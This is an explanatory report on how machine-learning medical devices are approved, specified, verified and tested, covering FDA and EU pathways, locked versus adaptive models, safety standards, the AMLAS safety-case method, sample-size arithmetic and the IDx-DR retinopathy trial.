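# Testing and Approving Machine-Learning Medical Devices Whose Behaviour Can Change

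## How medical devices are approved and what makes a learning device different

A medical device is a product that its maker intends to be used to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and that does not work mainly by chemical action in the body, as a drug does. Tongue depressors, pacemakers and software that checks scans for tumours are all medical devices. Some of this software uses machine learning, which means its developers fit a model to thousands of past cases instead of writing out rules, and the model then produces an answer for each new patient. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell such a product. In the European Union, an independent certification body usually decides. Both systems work by fixing a design, stating what it must do and collecting evidence that it does so. This process is harder to apply to machine learning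 because a model may change after approval, act without anyone checking its decision, or produce outputs too varied to test one by one.

### What counts as a device

US law defines a device by its purpose, so the same code can fall inside or outside the definition. A program that transcribes a doctor's notes probably lies outside the FDA's remit, but if it also suggests a diagnosis, the FDA can regulate that function as a medical device (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, *FDA Oversight*, 2025).

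In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists programs for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and the storage or display of certain results. Some tools that make recommendations to clinicians are also exempt, if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This condition is hard for machine-learning tools to meet, because people can seldom review the basis for a recommendation from a model with millions of parameters. FDA guidance from 2022 warns that tools with complex, nontransparent algorithms may not qualify. The software that is still regulated is either standalone or built into hardware such as an ultrasound machine.

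The rest of the approval process depends on the device's intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting the maker states for it. US submissions divide this into a general "intended use" and more specific "indications for use", which name the conditions and patient groups. Reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the stated use. In one FDA example, reported by Healthcare Dive in December 2024, software analyses pictures of skin lesions to help primary care doctors with diagnosis. The maker could plan in advance to support more types of camera, but offering the software directly to patients would take a new application, even if the model stayed the same. That is because doctors photograph lesions that already look suspicious to them, while people at home may photograph any mole they have, in any light, so an error rate measured in the clinic is a poor guide to the error rate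 at home.

Because the maker writes the statement of intended use, it has considerable influence over whether regulators review the device at all. In 2024 the diabetes technology company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature uses each user's data to offer wellness advice, and Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release, according to MedTech Dive.

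### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I holds low-risk products such as tongue depressors, Class II holds moderate-risk ones, and Class III holds devices that sustain life or pose significant risk. Many Class I devices and some Class II devices need no review before sale. Most machine-learning devices are in Class II and usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance.

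A company seeking 510(k) clearance has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, as long as the difference raises no new kind of safety question and performance data show that the new device works as well as the predicate. Often no clinical trial is needed. A learning device can therefore be cleared by comparison with one that does not learn. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, traced the predicates for the machine-learning devices that the FDA cleared in 2024 and found 141 distinct ones, of which 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

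The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type and sets "special controls", the requirements that later devices of that type must also meet. The new device can then serve as a predicate. In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts a stroke team when a CT scan seems to show a blocked major artery in the brain. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 85 later 510(k) clearances from 27 groups of manufacturers under the product code created by that decision. Almarie and colleagues put the median time from submission to decision in 2024 at 372 days for De Novo and 151 days for 510(k).

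Class III devices go through premarket approval. The company must show with clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective, and can't rely on the device's resemblance to an older product.

In Europe, manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices certify their own products. For the rest, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to assess devices against the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, has its own requirements for high-risk systems, including medical software. Manufacturers have complained of double regulation, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the European Parliament and Council rejected one proposal for reducing the overlap. Notified bodies have also been short of capacity. In *Regulating radiology AI medical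 devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) cite a July 2023 survey of 35 notified bodies in which only seven offered an audit within a year. Long waits matter more for software than for a hip implant because, as *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* points out, any significant change to the algorithm needs a new conformity assessment.

### Verification and validation

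Whatever the approval route, the evidence comes from verification, which checks that the device meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that it meets users' and patients' needs in its intended use.

A kitchen timer's specification might call for a beep of 70 decibels within one second of the set time. To verify the timer, an engineer runs it a hundred times and checks it with a stopwatch and a sound meter. To validate it, somebody gives it to cooks, including some who are hard of hearing, to use in kitchens with the extractor fan on. The timer can pass every verification test and still be too quiet for those cooks to hear if whoever wrote the specification chose 70 decibels in a quiet office.

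For software that detects fractures, verification can show that the program finds them at the specified rate on a stored set of X-rays. Validation must show that it helps the doctors described in the intended use, with their patients and equipment. Both are harder with a learned model, because an engineer cannot check rules that nobody wrote line by line against the specification, and the stored X-rays may not resemble next year's.

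Test results of either kind also describe only the version tested. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. That expectation is reasonable for a device such as a catheter.

### Change, autonomy and open-ended output

People who worry about "AI that learns" in medicine often have several different things in mind, and the differences matter for testing.

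One difference is that a learning device can change after approval. A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. They stay fixed between the manufacturer's releases in a locked model, but change during use in an adaptive one, without a new release for each change. The FDA has offered the example of an intensive care alarm that reads a patient's heart tracing, blood pressure and blood oxygen and alerts staff at the onset of instability. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model on more data to cut false alarms, tests the result and releases it. One locked model has replaced another, and the company need not make a new submission if the FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan covering that update along with the device. If each hospital's copy instead retrained itself every night on that hospital's patients, the model would be adaptive, and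 within a month the copies would differ from one another and from the device the FDA reviewed.

Papers differ in what they mean by "adaptive". *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) uses the word for a type of continual learning model that developers retrain in distinct, versioned stages, as opposed to models that update with every new case. Under the narrower definition, a model is adaptive only if its parameters change without a new release, so most of these staged models would count as a series of locked models.

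Separately, a device may act autonomously, meaning that it carries out a clinical decision without a person approving it first. Implanted defibrillators, which deliver a shock when the heart's rhythm meets certain criteria, did this long before machine learning reached medicine. The stroke software, by contrast, only calls a specialist to look at the scan. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which composes text or images. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's scale, which runs from software that supplies information to software that takes action by itself. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke, which directs nobody to do anything, with an instruction to a patient to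 seek emergency care. The patient can still ignore the instruction, but no clinician has had a chance to catch an error in it. A test that measured only how well doctors perform with the software's help would miss that risk.

The form of the output also affects how easily a device can be tested. A fracture detector marks a spot on the image or leaves it blank, and testers can score each answer against a radiologist's. Software that drafts a whole radiology report is harder to score, because two good reports on the same scan may hardly share a sentence, and a bad one can be wrong in a way that no tester anticipated. Such products are close to the market. In November 2026 the company Harrison.ai announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that its report-drafting software had obtained this status, which brings closer contact with FDA reviewers but does not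 give permission to sell.

None of these properties implies the others. If a trained model with frozen parameters replaced the defibrillator's rules, the device would be locked but would act autonomously. The self-retraining alarm is adaptive but only advises a nurse, who decides what to do. A report-drafting model can be locked and advisory, with a radiologist correcting and signing every draft. Limbic, a company in an FDA pilot that exempts participants from authorisation before sale, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The agent's output is open-ended, and a clinician can hardly approve each sentence of a live conversation before the patient hears it, whether or not the model changes.

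Open-ended models can also meet one part of the usual definition of "locked" without the other. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* quotes that definition, under which an algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. A fracture detector that does not change with use also gives the same result for the same input. A language model generally picks its words partly at random, so one with frozen parameters can give two different answers to the same question. Running a test once therefore does not establish what it will do the next time.

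### What the FDA has authorised so far

The newest full count, by Alshahrani, uses a copy of the FDA's public list made in October 2026. The list contained 1,614 authorisations, with decision dates from September 1995 to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Successive versions of a product get separate entries. The company Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries for six product names, mostly because the FDA cleared its triage software again for different findings. Merging such repeats leaves about 1,195 distinct devices, 95.1% of which came through 510(k). Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

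Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries on the FDA's list. About a quarter of all entries are imaging systems such as CT and ultrasound machines, in which the AI typically sharpens the picture or helps position the patient but does not make a diagnosis. The list is incomplete. According to the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, and it adds some late. Almarie and colleagues found 168 devices for 2024 when they checked the list in May 2025, while Alshahrani's later copy had 235 for the same year.

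Kim (2026) and Alshahrani disagree about what the 96% means. Kim, writing in a law review, calls substantial equivalence "fundamentally incompatible" with AI systems and takes the figure as a clear sign that regulation has failed. Alshahrani is more cautious, arguing that heavy use of 510(k) does not by itself show weak oversight because it is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind. But Alshahrani acknowledges that most AI devices therefore reached the market by comparison with a predicate and not on independent evidence of clinical benefit. The cautious interpretation fits the figure better, because a share of clearances does not measure how good the evidence was in each file. Kim's objection is stronger when the predicate contained no machine learning, since experience with such a product offers little guidance on how a trained model will fail at a new hospital.

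None of the list's six fields records whether a device is locked. The clearest official statement dates from November 2024, when Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, which means that all authorised devices were locked at that time. Reviews from 2026 are less precise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes most current devices as using fixed algorithms, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, calls most medical AI systems now in use effectively locked. Neither identifies an exception.

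Even from one release to the next, devices seem to change little. González and colleagues cite a finding that updates with new data were reported for only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices. After three decades of authorisations, regulators therefore have a lot of experience with fixed models but almost none with models that change in use. They have none with generative devices. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had yet to authorise one.

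## Writing requirements and verifying software that was learned from data

Freezing a model's parameters stops it from changing, but the model is still hard to verify because nobody has written a specification for the most important thing it does. Device makers normally use design controls to show that a product does what it should. These are required, documented steps that link user needs to specifications, tests and releases. They work well for rules that an engineer wrote but much less well for patterns that a model learned from examples.

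### From user need to release

Manufacturers have had to follow design controls in the United States since June 1997. Since 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the agency has based its regulation on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 review of pathology devices, observed that the older US rules were already highly similar to the standard, so the design steps change little. However, the new regulation specifically requires risk management, and FDA inspectors now use a procedure that matches the regulation.

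The work starts from a user need, stated in ordinary language. Engineers turn it into design inputs, which are requirements precise enough to test. The design outputs are what they produce to meet those requirements, such as drawings, code or a trained model. Verification checks whether the outputs meet the inputs, and validation tests whether the finished device meets the user need. Release is the signed decision to ship the version that passed.

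A traceability table records the links between these steps. When a requirement changes or a hospital reports a fault, the maker has to work out which designs, tests and risk controls to review again. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) describes this as a demanding traceability problem. The table below follows two requirements from start to finish, using illustrative thresholds.

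| Step | Insulin pump | Eye-screening software |
|---|---|---|
| User need | The pump must not push low glucose lower | People with diabetes need treatment before they lose sight |
| Design input | At or below 70 mg/dL, or without a valid reading, never raise the dose | Flag at least 90% of eyes that need referral and clear at least 85% of those that do not |
| Design output | A few lines of code that block the increase | Millions of parameters, with the data and settings that produced them |
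| Verification | Try readings of 69, 70 and 71 and a missing reading; every test must pass | Run the model on labelled images it has never seen and compare two averages with the targets |
| Validation | People with diabetes use the pump in daily life | Clinics use the software on their own patients and cameras |
| Release | Sign off with no failed test | Sign off with a known share of wrong answers |

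The insulin rule fits the table easily. The code checks whether there is a valid reading, whether it is at or below 70, and whether the new dose would exceed the present one. These three yes-or-no conditions have at most eight combinations, so a tester can try them all. The readings of 69, 70 and 71 are boundary tests. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", the code would pass at 69 and 71 but fail at 70. If a pump in somebody's home later raises the dose at 65, the maker can trace the complaint to the requirement, the line of code and the test, and find out which of them was wrong.

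No line of code corresponds to the requirement "detect diabetic eye disease". Rule-based programs behave predictably, but *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* noted in 2019 that they have struggled with the breadth of information that goes into a diagnosis. Developers therefore collect retinal photographs, ask specialists to label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The labelled photographs and a target score are the only specification of what the disease looks like.

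### Safety classes and risk

Much of the detail in these steps comes from two international standards. IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, sets out the life cycle of medical software, from planning, requirements and architecture through coding and testing to release, maintenance and the handling of faults. The amount of work it requires depends on the software's safety class. Failure of class A software cannot injure anyone, failure of class B software can cause a non-serious injury, and failure of class C software can cause serious injury or death. To choose the class, a team assumes that the software will fail and asks what harm could follow. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption serves only to choose the class. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, which describes quality-assurance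 software for a radiotherapy unit, reports a major difference in time and cost between class A and class B.

The insulin controller belongs in class C. The eye software probably does too if no clinician looks at the images it clears, since missed disease can lead to blindness. But following IEC 62304 gives little assurance about the trained model. A team can follow every step for the code that loads the photograph, runs the network and displays the result, but the model that decides whether the eye is diseased is a file of numbers, and a reviewer learns almost nothing by reading it.

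ISO 14971 covers risk, which it defines as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A team identifies hazards (possible sources of harm) and the situations that expose people to them, estimates each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, adds controls where it is not, and judges the risk that remains. For the pump, the hazard is excess insulin. The hazardous situation is the pump raising the dose while the user is asleep with a glucose of 65, and the harm is a seizure or death. The rule in the table is the control, and its tests show that it works.

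The eye software needs a different sort of estimate, because its probability of harm depends on an error rate that nobody knows until the model exists. If 50 of every 1,000 people screened need referral and the software catches 90% of them, it misses five. How many of those five lose sight depends on how soon somebody examines them again. A company that has spent two years on a model will be tempted to accept whatever error rate it achieves. ISO (2026), in its draft guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, tells makers to set acceptance criteria at the start, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria.

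### What disappears with the written rule

If a clinic reports that the eye software cleared a plainly diseased eye, the engineers cannot trace the miss to a faulty line of the design. They also cannot call it a breach of the requirement, because the requirement allows the software to miss one diseased eye in ten. A single wrong answer from the pump proves a defect, but wrong answers from the eye software count as expected errors until there are enough of them to bring its average below the required level.

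Learned models are also harder to repair. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that when a model fails a test, developers struggle to see what to change. Developers can add the image it missed to the training set and retrain until the model gets it right, but this may leave the wider fault in place.

Boundary tests are not meaningful here because nobody knows where, among all possible photographs, the model's answer changes from "refer" to "clear", and it may change in many places. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rainfall. Tests at evenly spaced values show safe behaviour everywhere except at three separate points, so the testers need more data around those points to find where the unsafe behaviour begins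 and ends.

Regression tests are existing tests that programmers rerun after each change, and normally every one must pass again. Suppose the eye model catches 900 of 1,000 diseased eyes in the test set, and 920 after retraining. It may have caught 50 that the old version missed and missed 30 that the old version caught. A rule based on average performance would allow this release despite the 30 new failures, but requiring every old test to pass would block it and probably nearly every other release.

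Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements engineers use to build and test it. The gap widens as perception and judgement move from an accountable person to the model. They concede that leaving requirements implicit in the data is part of the appeal of machine learning. This approach works poorly for rare events such as safety incidents, which may hardly appear in the data, so developers still need concrete requirements for them.

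### Ordinary software and exhaustive testing

Engineers rarely test ordinary programs exhaustively either. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testers typically try a few dozen.

The arithmetic is right, but testers of ordinary code can use the code's structure to choose their few dozen tests. Readings of 40 and 50 take the same path through the pump's code, so a pass at 40 is good evidence that it would also pass at 50. Where the stakes justify the expense, engineers can also replace sampling with proof. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for a formal verification company, describes mathematical methods that can prove code meets its specification in every execution the specification allows, or return the exact sequence of inputs that makes it fail. Engineers already use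 such methods for rail, aviation and nuclear control systems. According to the paper, makers of artificial organs seldom hold their software to that standard, so the objection is partly right about current practice.

Engineers can also prove that a neural network has certain properties. Hawkins and colleagues cite a proof that, in a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, the regions of input that trigger an alert contain no inconsistent alerts. For photographs, the provable properties are usually much weaker, for instance that the network's answer for one particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. As Hawkins and colleagues remark, engineers can learn little from such a proof about how a network performs on images taken in rain, and they would learn as little about the effect of a smudged lens in an eye clinic.

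Verifying learned software is difficult more because its requirements can be hard to state than because it was learned. If a learned model set insulin doses from a handful of numbers, engineers could in principle prove that it never raises the dose when blood glucose is 70 mg/dL or below, because they can write that condition down. Engineers cannot prove that a network detects eye disease, because they can specify the disease only by pointing to examples.

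### Building a safety argument with AMLAS

If no list of passed tests can show that a device is safe, the maker has to argue for its safety from several kinds of evidence. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and the AMLAS method from the University of York is a procedure for building one for a machine-learning component. Each of its six stages produces documents and part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

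Scoping determines how much of the system's safety depends on the model. For eye screening, the team describes the clinic, the cameras, the patients and what happens after each result. If a specialist independently checks every image the model clears, safety depends less on the model, though the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust a machine. At this stage, the team writes the requirement without mentioning machine learning, for example "the system must not send home a patient who needs urgent treatment".

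In the requirements stage, the team translates that sentence into quantities it can measure on a model. Some measure performance, such as the rate of missed urgent cases, and others measure robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as images from an older camera. Experts then review the translation, or the team simulates a system that meets the requirements and observes the outcome. Hawkins and colleagues note that the developer must therefore put a number on tolerable risk before the first patient arrives, whereas society has often left an accountable clinician to judge it case by case.

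Data management comes next, and much of the detail that would normally appear in a specification ends up here. The team writes requirements for the data under four headings:

- Relevance: the images come from the kinds of camera that the clinics use.
- Completeness: they cover the range of patients and conditions in the intended use.
- Accuracy: the labels are right.
- Balance: no important group is scarce.

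Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury for which men supplied 93.6% of the data, although hospitals would use it for women too. They also cite a model whose errors fell by 30% when its developers replaced the majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels that the same three had agreed on through discussion. When the labels serve as the specification, a disagreement among specialists is a flaw in the specification. Completeness is hard to achieve because combinations of conditions multiply. For a model that recognises 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already make 16,856 cases, and the team has to justify any for which it has no data.

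The team splits the data into three sets. Developers build models with one and compare candidates on another. A separate group assembles the third, the verification data, and tries to make the model fail using difficult but realistic cases. The developers never see this set, because otherwise they could tune the model to those cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

During model learning, developers record why they chose one type of model over another and where they set its thresholds. They then choose among candidate models with different strengths. The guidance gives the example of a system that sorts retinal patients into four levels of urgency. It labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the eight specialists who read the same cases did so 20 times. This comparison is more useful to a safety engineer than overall accuracy, because a patient can lose their sight if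 an urgent case is mistaken for a routine one.

Model verification requires people sufficiently independent of the developers to carry out at least one test or proof for every safety requirement. Robustness tests are part of this step. If a chest X-ray classifier must tolerate a tilt of 15 degrees, for example, testers can rotate each image one degree at a time and look for the point at which the answer changes. They can also add blur gradually. Such tests restore something like boundary testing, but only for the kinds of variation that testers thought to include.

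The last stage, deployment, deals with the errors that remain. The team predicts and records how the model will go wrong, then designs the surrounding system to handle those errors. Ordinary code can reject blurred photographs, refuse images from unsupported cameras and pass cases to a person when the model's confidence is low. A learned insulin model can sit behind the hand-written rule from the table, which blocks any increase at low glucose whatever the model recommends. That rule can go through conventional design controls, and it is probably the most valuable safeguard for dosing devices. Such rules do much less for diagnosis, because a check that caught every case of eye disease the model missed would have to be better than the model at detecting it.

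The finished safety case links each claim to its evidence and states its assumptions, so a reviewer can see where to challenge it. These links are weaker than those in the pump's traceability table, which each end in a pass or a fail. AMLAS also assumes that others have set the system's safety requirements correctly, and it supplies no thresholds. Applying it takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies the whole method to one pedestrian-detection component in an emergency braking system, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence.

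In medicine, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, to link bedside hazards with requirements on the model. The original guidance focuses on models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, using a simple driving task as its example. Both versions would be difficult to use for an adaptive device. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update, so a hospital whose model retrained itself each night would have to run new integration tests each morning.

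### The standards in 2025 and 2026

Formal standards are only now beginning to address these questions. In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine-learning devices and adds no new requirements. According to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), by the testing and certification organisation NSF, the document's most useful part is a table of hazards, the events that lead to harm, and possible controls. NSF also finds that the document covers what makers should worry about, but rarely how much or how to measure it. For example, it mentions sample sizes, the reliability of labels and thresholds for detecting drift without explaining any of them in detail.

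ISO excludes large language models and generative AI from the document. NSF considers this exclusion imprecise, because a manufacturer can restrict a language model to a few fixed answers and use it as a classifier.

The revision of IEC 62304 is further off. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and that publication might slip to 2029. NSF reports that the draft would replace the three safety classes with two levels by merging B and C. It would cover software that contains AI, but the proposed scope, reproduced in BSI's *Medical device software*, excludes data quality and the validation of an AI's emergent behaviour, which largely determine whether a machine-learning device works. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) adds that the July working draft confines its AI guidance to an annex with no mandatory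 requirements.

Other documents are filling parts of the gap. IEC PAS 63621, a specification for managing the data in AI devices, came out in 2026. BSI says the sector had previously lacked a unified framework for this. IEC's draft standard *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* covers locked models and models that learn under the manufacturer's control, with an annex for models that keep learning in the field. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments on the draft until 24 September.

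The US FDA published draft guidance on the full life cycle of AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, calls data management the most detailed part of the draft and notes that the draft sets no minimum performance for patient subgroups and is unclear about models that update themselves. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its lower-priority list, and Chen did not expect it before late 2026 or 2027.

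Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs. But the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does not explain how a maker should write design inputs for a generative device, whose outputs vary. In Lenz's view, the agency should arguably have addressed that question before risk levels and methods of assessment.

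## Measuring the performance of one fixed version

Once a maker has set its acceptance criteria and frozen the model, it has to measure how often the device is right about patients like those it is intended for. For a device that gives a yes-or-no result, the measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

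Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes come for eye screening and 100 of them need a specialist. Software with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90% flags 87 of the 100 and misses 13. It also flags 90 of the 900 people who don't need a specialist, so only about half of its 177 referrals are right. In a clinic where 20 people in 1,000 need a specialist, the same software would make about 115 referrals, of which 17 would be right. The share of a device's referrals that are right can therefore be much lower in a new clinic even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

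### Test sets and reference standards

The maker measures both numbers on test cases that the developers have never seen, as with the verification data in AMLAS. The training and test sets must contain different patients, because a model trained on a patient's left eye has an unfair advantage on the right one. They should preferably also come from different hospitals. According to MedTech Dive's account of the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, a model can be over-trained on features of images from one scanner or site. If the sickest patients at one hospital all go to the clinic with the newer camera, a model can score well by recognising which images came from that camera. Testing on more images from the same hospital would not reveal this, but testing on images from several other sites probably would.

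In its non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks makers how they collected and labelled their test data, how they kept it independent and how well it represents the intended patients. A lawyers' summary on Mondaq notes that makers may clean their training data but should leave the test data alone, because clinics will send blurred photographs as well as sharp ones. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft also refers to results for subgroups of patients and to studies of whether the device gives the same answer on repeated measurements. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has since made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal 2027.

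Every test case also needs a reference standard, the best available judgement of the correct answer, to compare with the device's output. A panel of specialists often provides it. Small errors in the reference standard can greatly distort the result. If a perfect device is tested on the same 1,000 people, and the specialists wrongly label 2% of the 900 healthy people as diseased, 118 people will be labelled as diseased. The device flags only the 100 who have the disease, so its measured sensitivity is 85%. A device can also score too well if the specialists see only the photographs given to the device, because neither can detect disease that the photographs do not show.

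Besides its acceptance criteria, the maker has to choose a cut-off, which turns the score that most models produce into "refer" or "clear". Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but refers more healthy people. A team that chose the cut-off after seeing the test results could pick the one that happened to look best on those patients, so a careful protocol fixes in advance the cut-off, the required sensitivity and specificity, and the subgroups to examine.

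### How many patients a test needs

A measured sensitivity is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of diseased patients in the test. If the true sensitivity is p and the test includes n diseased patients, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of estimates fall within z = 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting that distance equal to d, the margin of error the maker will tolerate, and solving for n gives:

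n = z²p(1−p)/d²

For a sensitivity of 0.87 and a margin of five percentage points, the required sample size n is 3.84 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.0025, or about 174. These 174 people must all have the disease. If one person in ten has it, the maker has to screen about 1,740 people to find them. Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed.

| Margin of error on a sensitivity of 87% | Diseased patients | People screened at 10% prevalence |
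|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 174 | 1,740 |
| 2.5 points | 696 | 6,960 |
| 1 point | 4,345 | 43,450 |

Measuring performance in subgroups requires more participants. To measure it to within five percentage points in an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of patients, the maker needs 174 people with the disease from that group. Finding them means screening about 17,400 people, unless the maker deliberately recruits from the group.

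Rare failures need a different calculation, because the maker hopes to see none. If a device fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1−p)ⁿ. The maker wants n large enough that a device with an unacceptable p would have at most a 5% chance of doing so. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 cases without one. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases.

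For the insulin rule in the previous section, a tester could cover every combination of conditions with eight tests. Testing a learned model that had to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 diseased eyes would require 30,000 diseased patients, which means screening 300,000 people at 10% prevalence. A clinic network that saw 100 people a day would take more than eight years to screen that many.

These totals are for testing one version. A maker that released a retrained model every month and tested each from scratch, with a five-point margin, would need 20,880 people a year, each of whom would need an examination for the reference standard as well as the device's own photographs. Even then, the maker could not tell whether an update had raised sensitivity from 87% to 88%. Retraining weakens the evidence on rare failures most. It can introduce new errors, so 30,000 cases without a failure on one version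 do not strictly count towards the next.

Testing the old and new versions on the same patients requires fewer patients than running two separate trials, because only the cases where the versions disagree affect the comparison. Using a stored test set requires no recruitment, but the results become less trustworthy with repeated use, and testing on stored photographs cannot show how a nurse will cope with a new camera. If regulators demanded a new trial for every version, makers would probably update rarely and leave known weaknesses in place between trials.

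### The IDx-DR trial

The best-known full trial of one locked version tested IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The software gives a result without a specialist looking at the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind its authorisation. The maker, IDx, paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design.

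Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The company could not adjust its product during the study, because an outside firm locked and maintained the software and held the results and images. Existing staff at each practice took the photographs. None had photographed an eye before, and each received four hours of training. If the software rejected the images, the operator could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and try three more times.

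The reference standard came from better equipment and more experienced people. Certified photographers took wide, three-dimensional images of the same eyes with another camera, and also took cross-sectional scans, called optical coherence tomography (OCT). Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. The target condition was "more than mild" retinopathy, which included swelling at the centre of the retina.

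The planners calculated that they needed 149 people with the condition and 682 without it. The 149 is lower than the 174 needed to estimate sensitivity within five points because they were testing only whether sensitivity exceeded a minimum. Partway through, they recruited extra participants with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with the condition. They had already planned to correct the specificity result for this.

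819 participants had both a usable reference grading and a result from the software. The software flagged 173 of the 198 participants with the condition and gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without the condition. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

Both results exceed the paper's stated pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, those were the values the planners hoped for when they chose the sample size. The formal hypothesis test was easier to pass, because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Since the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, the trial gives strong evidence that the software catches more than three-quarters of cases but does not establish that it catches more than 85%.

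Missing results could also change the sensitivity estimate. Forty people had no completed reference grading. If all of those gradings had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, still above 75%. Another 33 people got no answer because the software rejected their images as too poor, and ten of them had the condition. Counting those ten as misses would lower the observed sensitivity to 83%, though a clinic that sends everyone without a result to a specialist would not miss them.

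The software mostly missed less severe cases. Judging by the photographs alone, only one of the 25 people it missed had sight-threatening disease. When the OCT scans were counted as well, it missed four of the 51 people with sight-threatening disease. It caught all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. But with so few patients, a device that missed one in six on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

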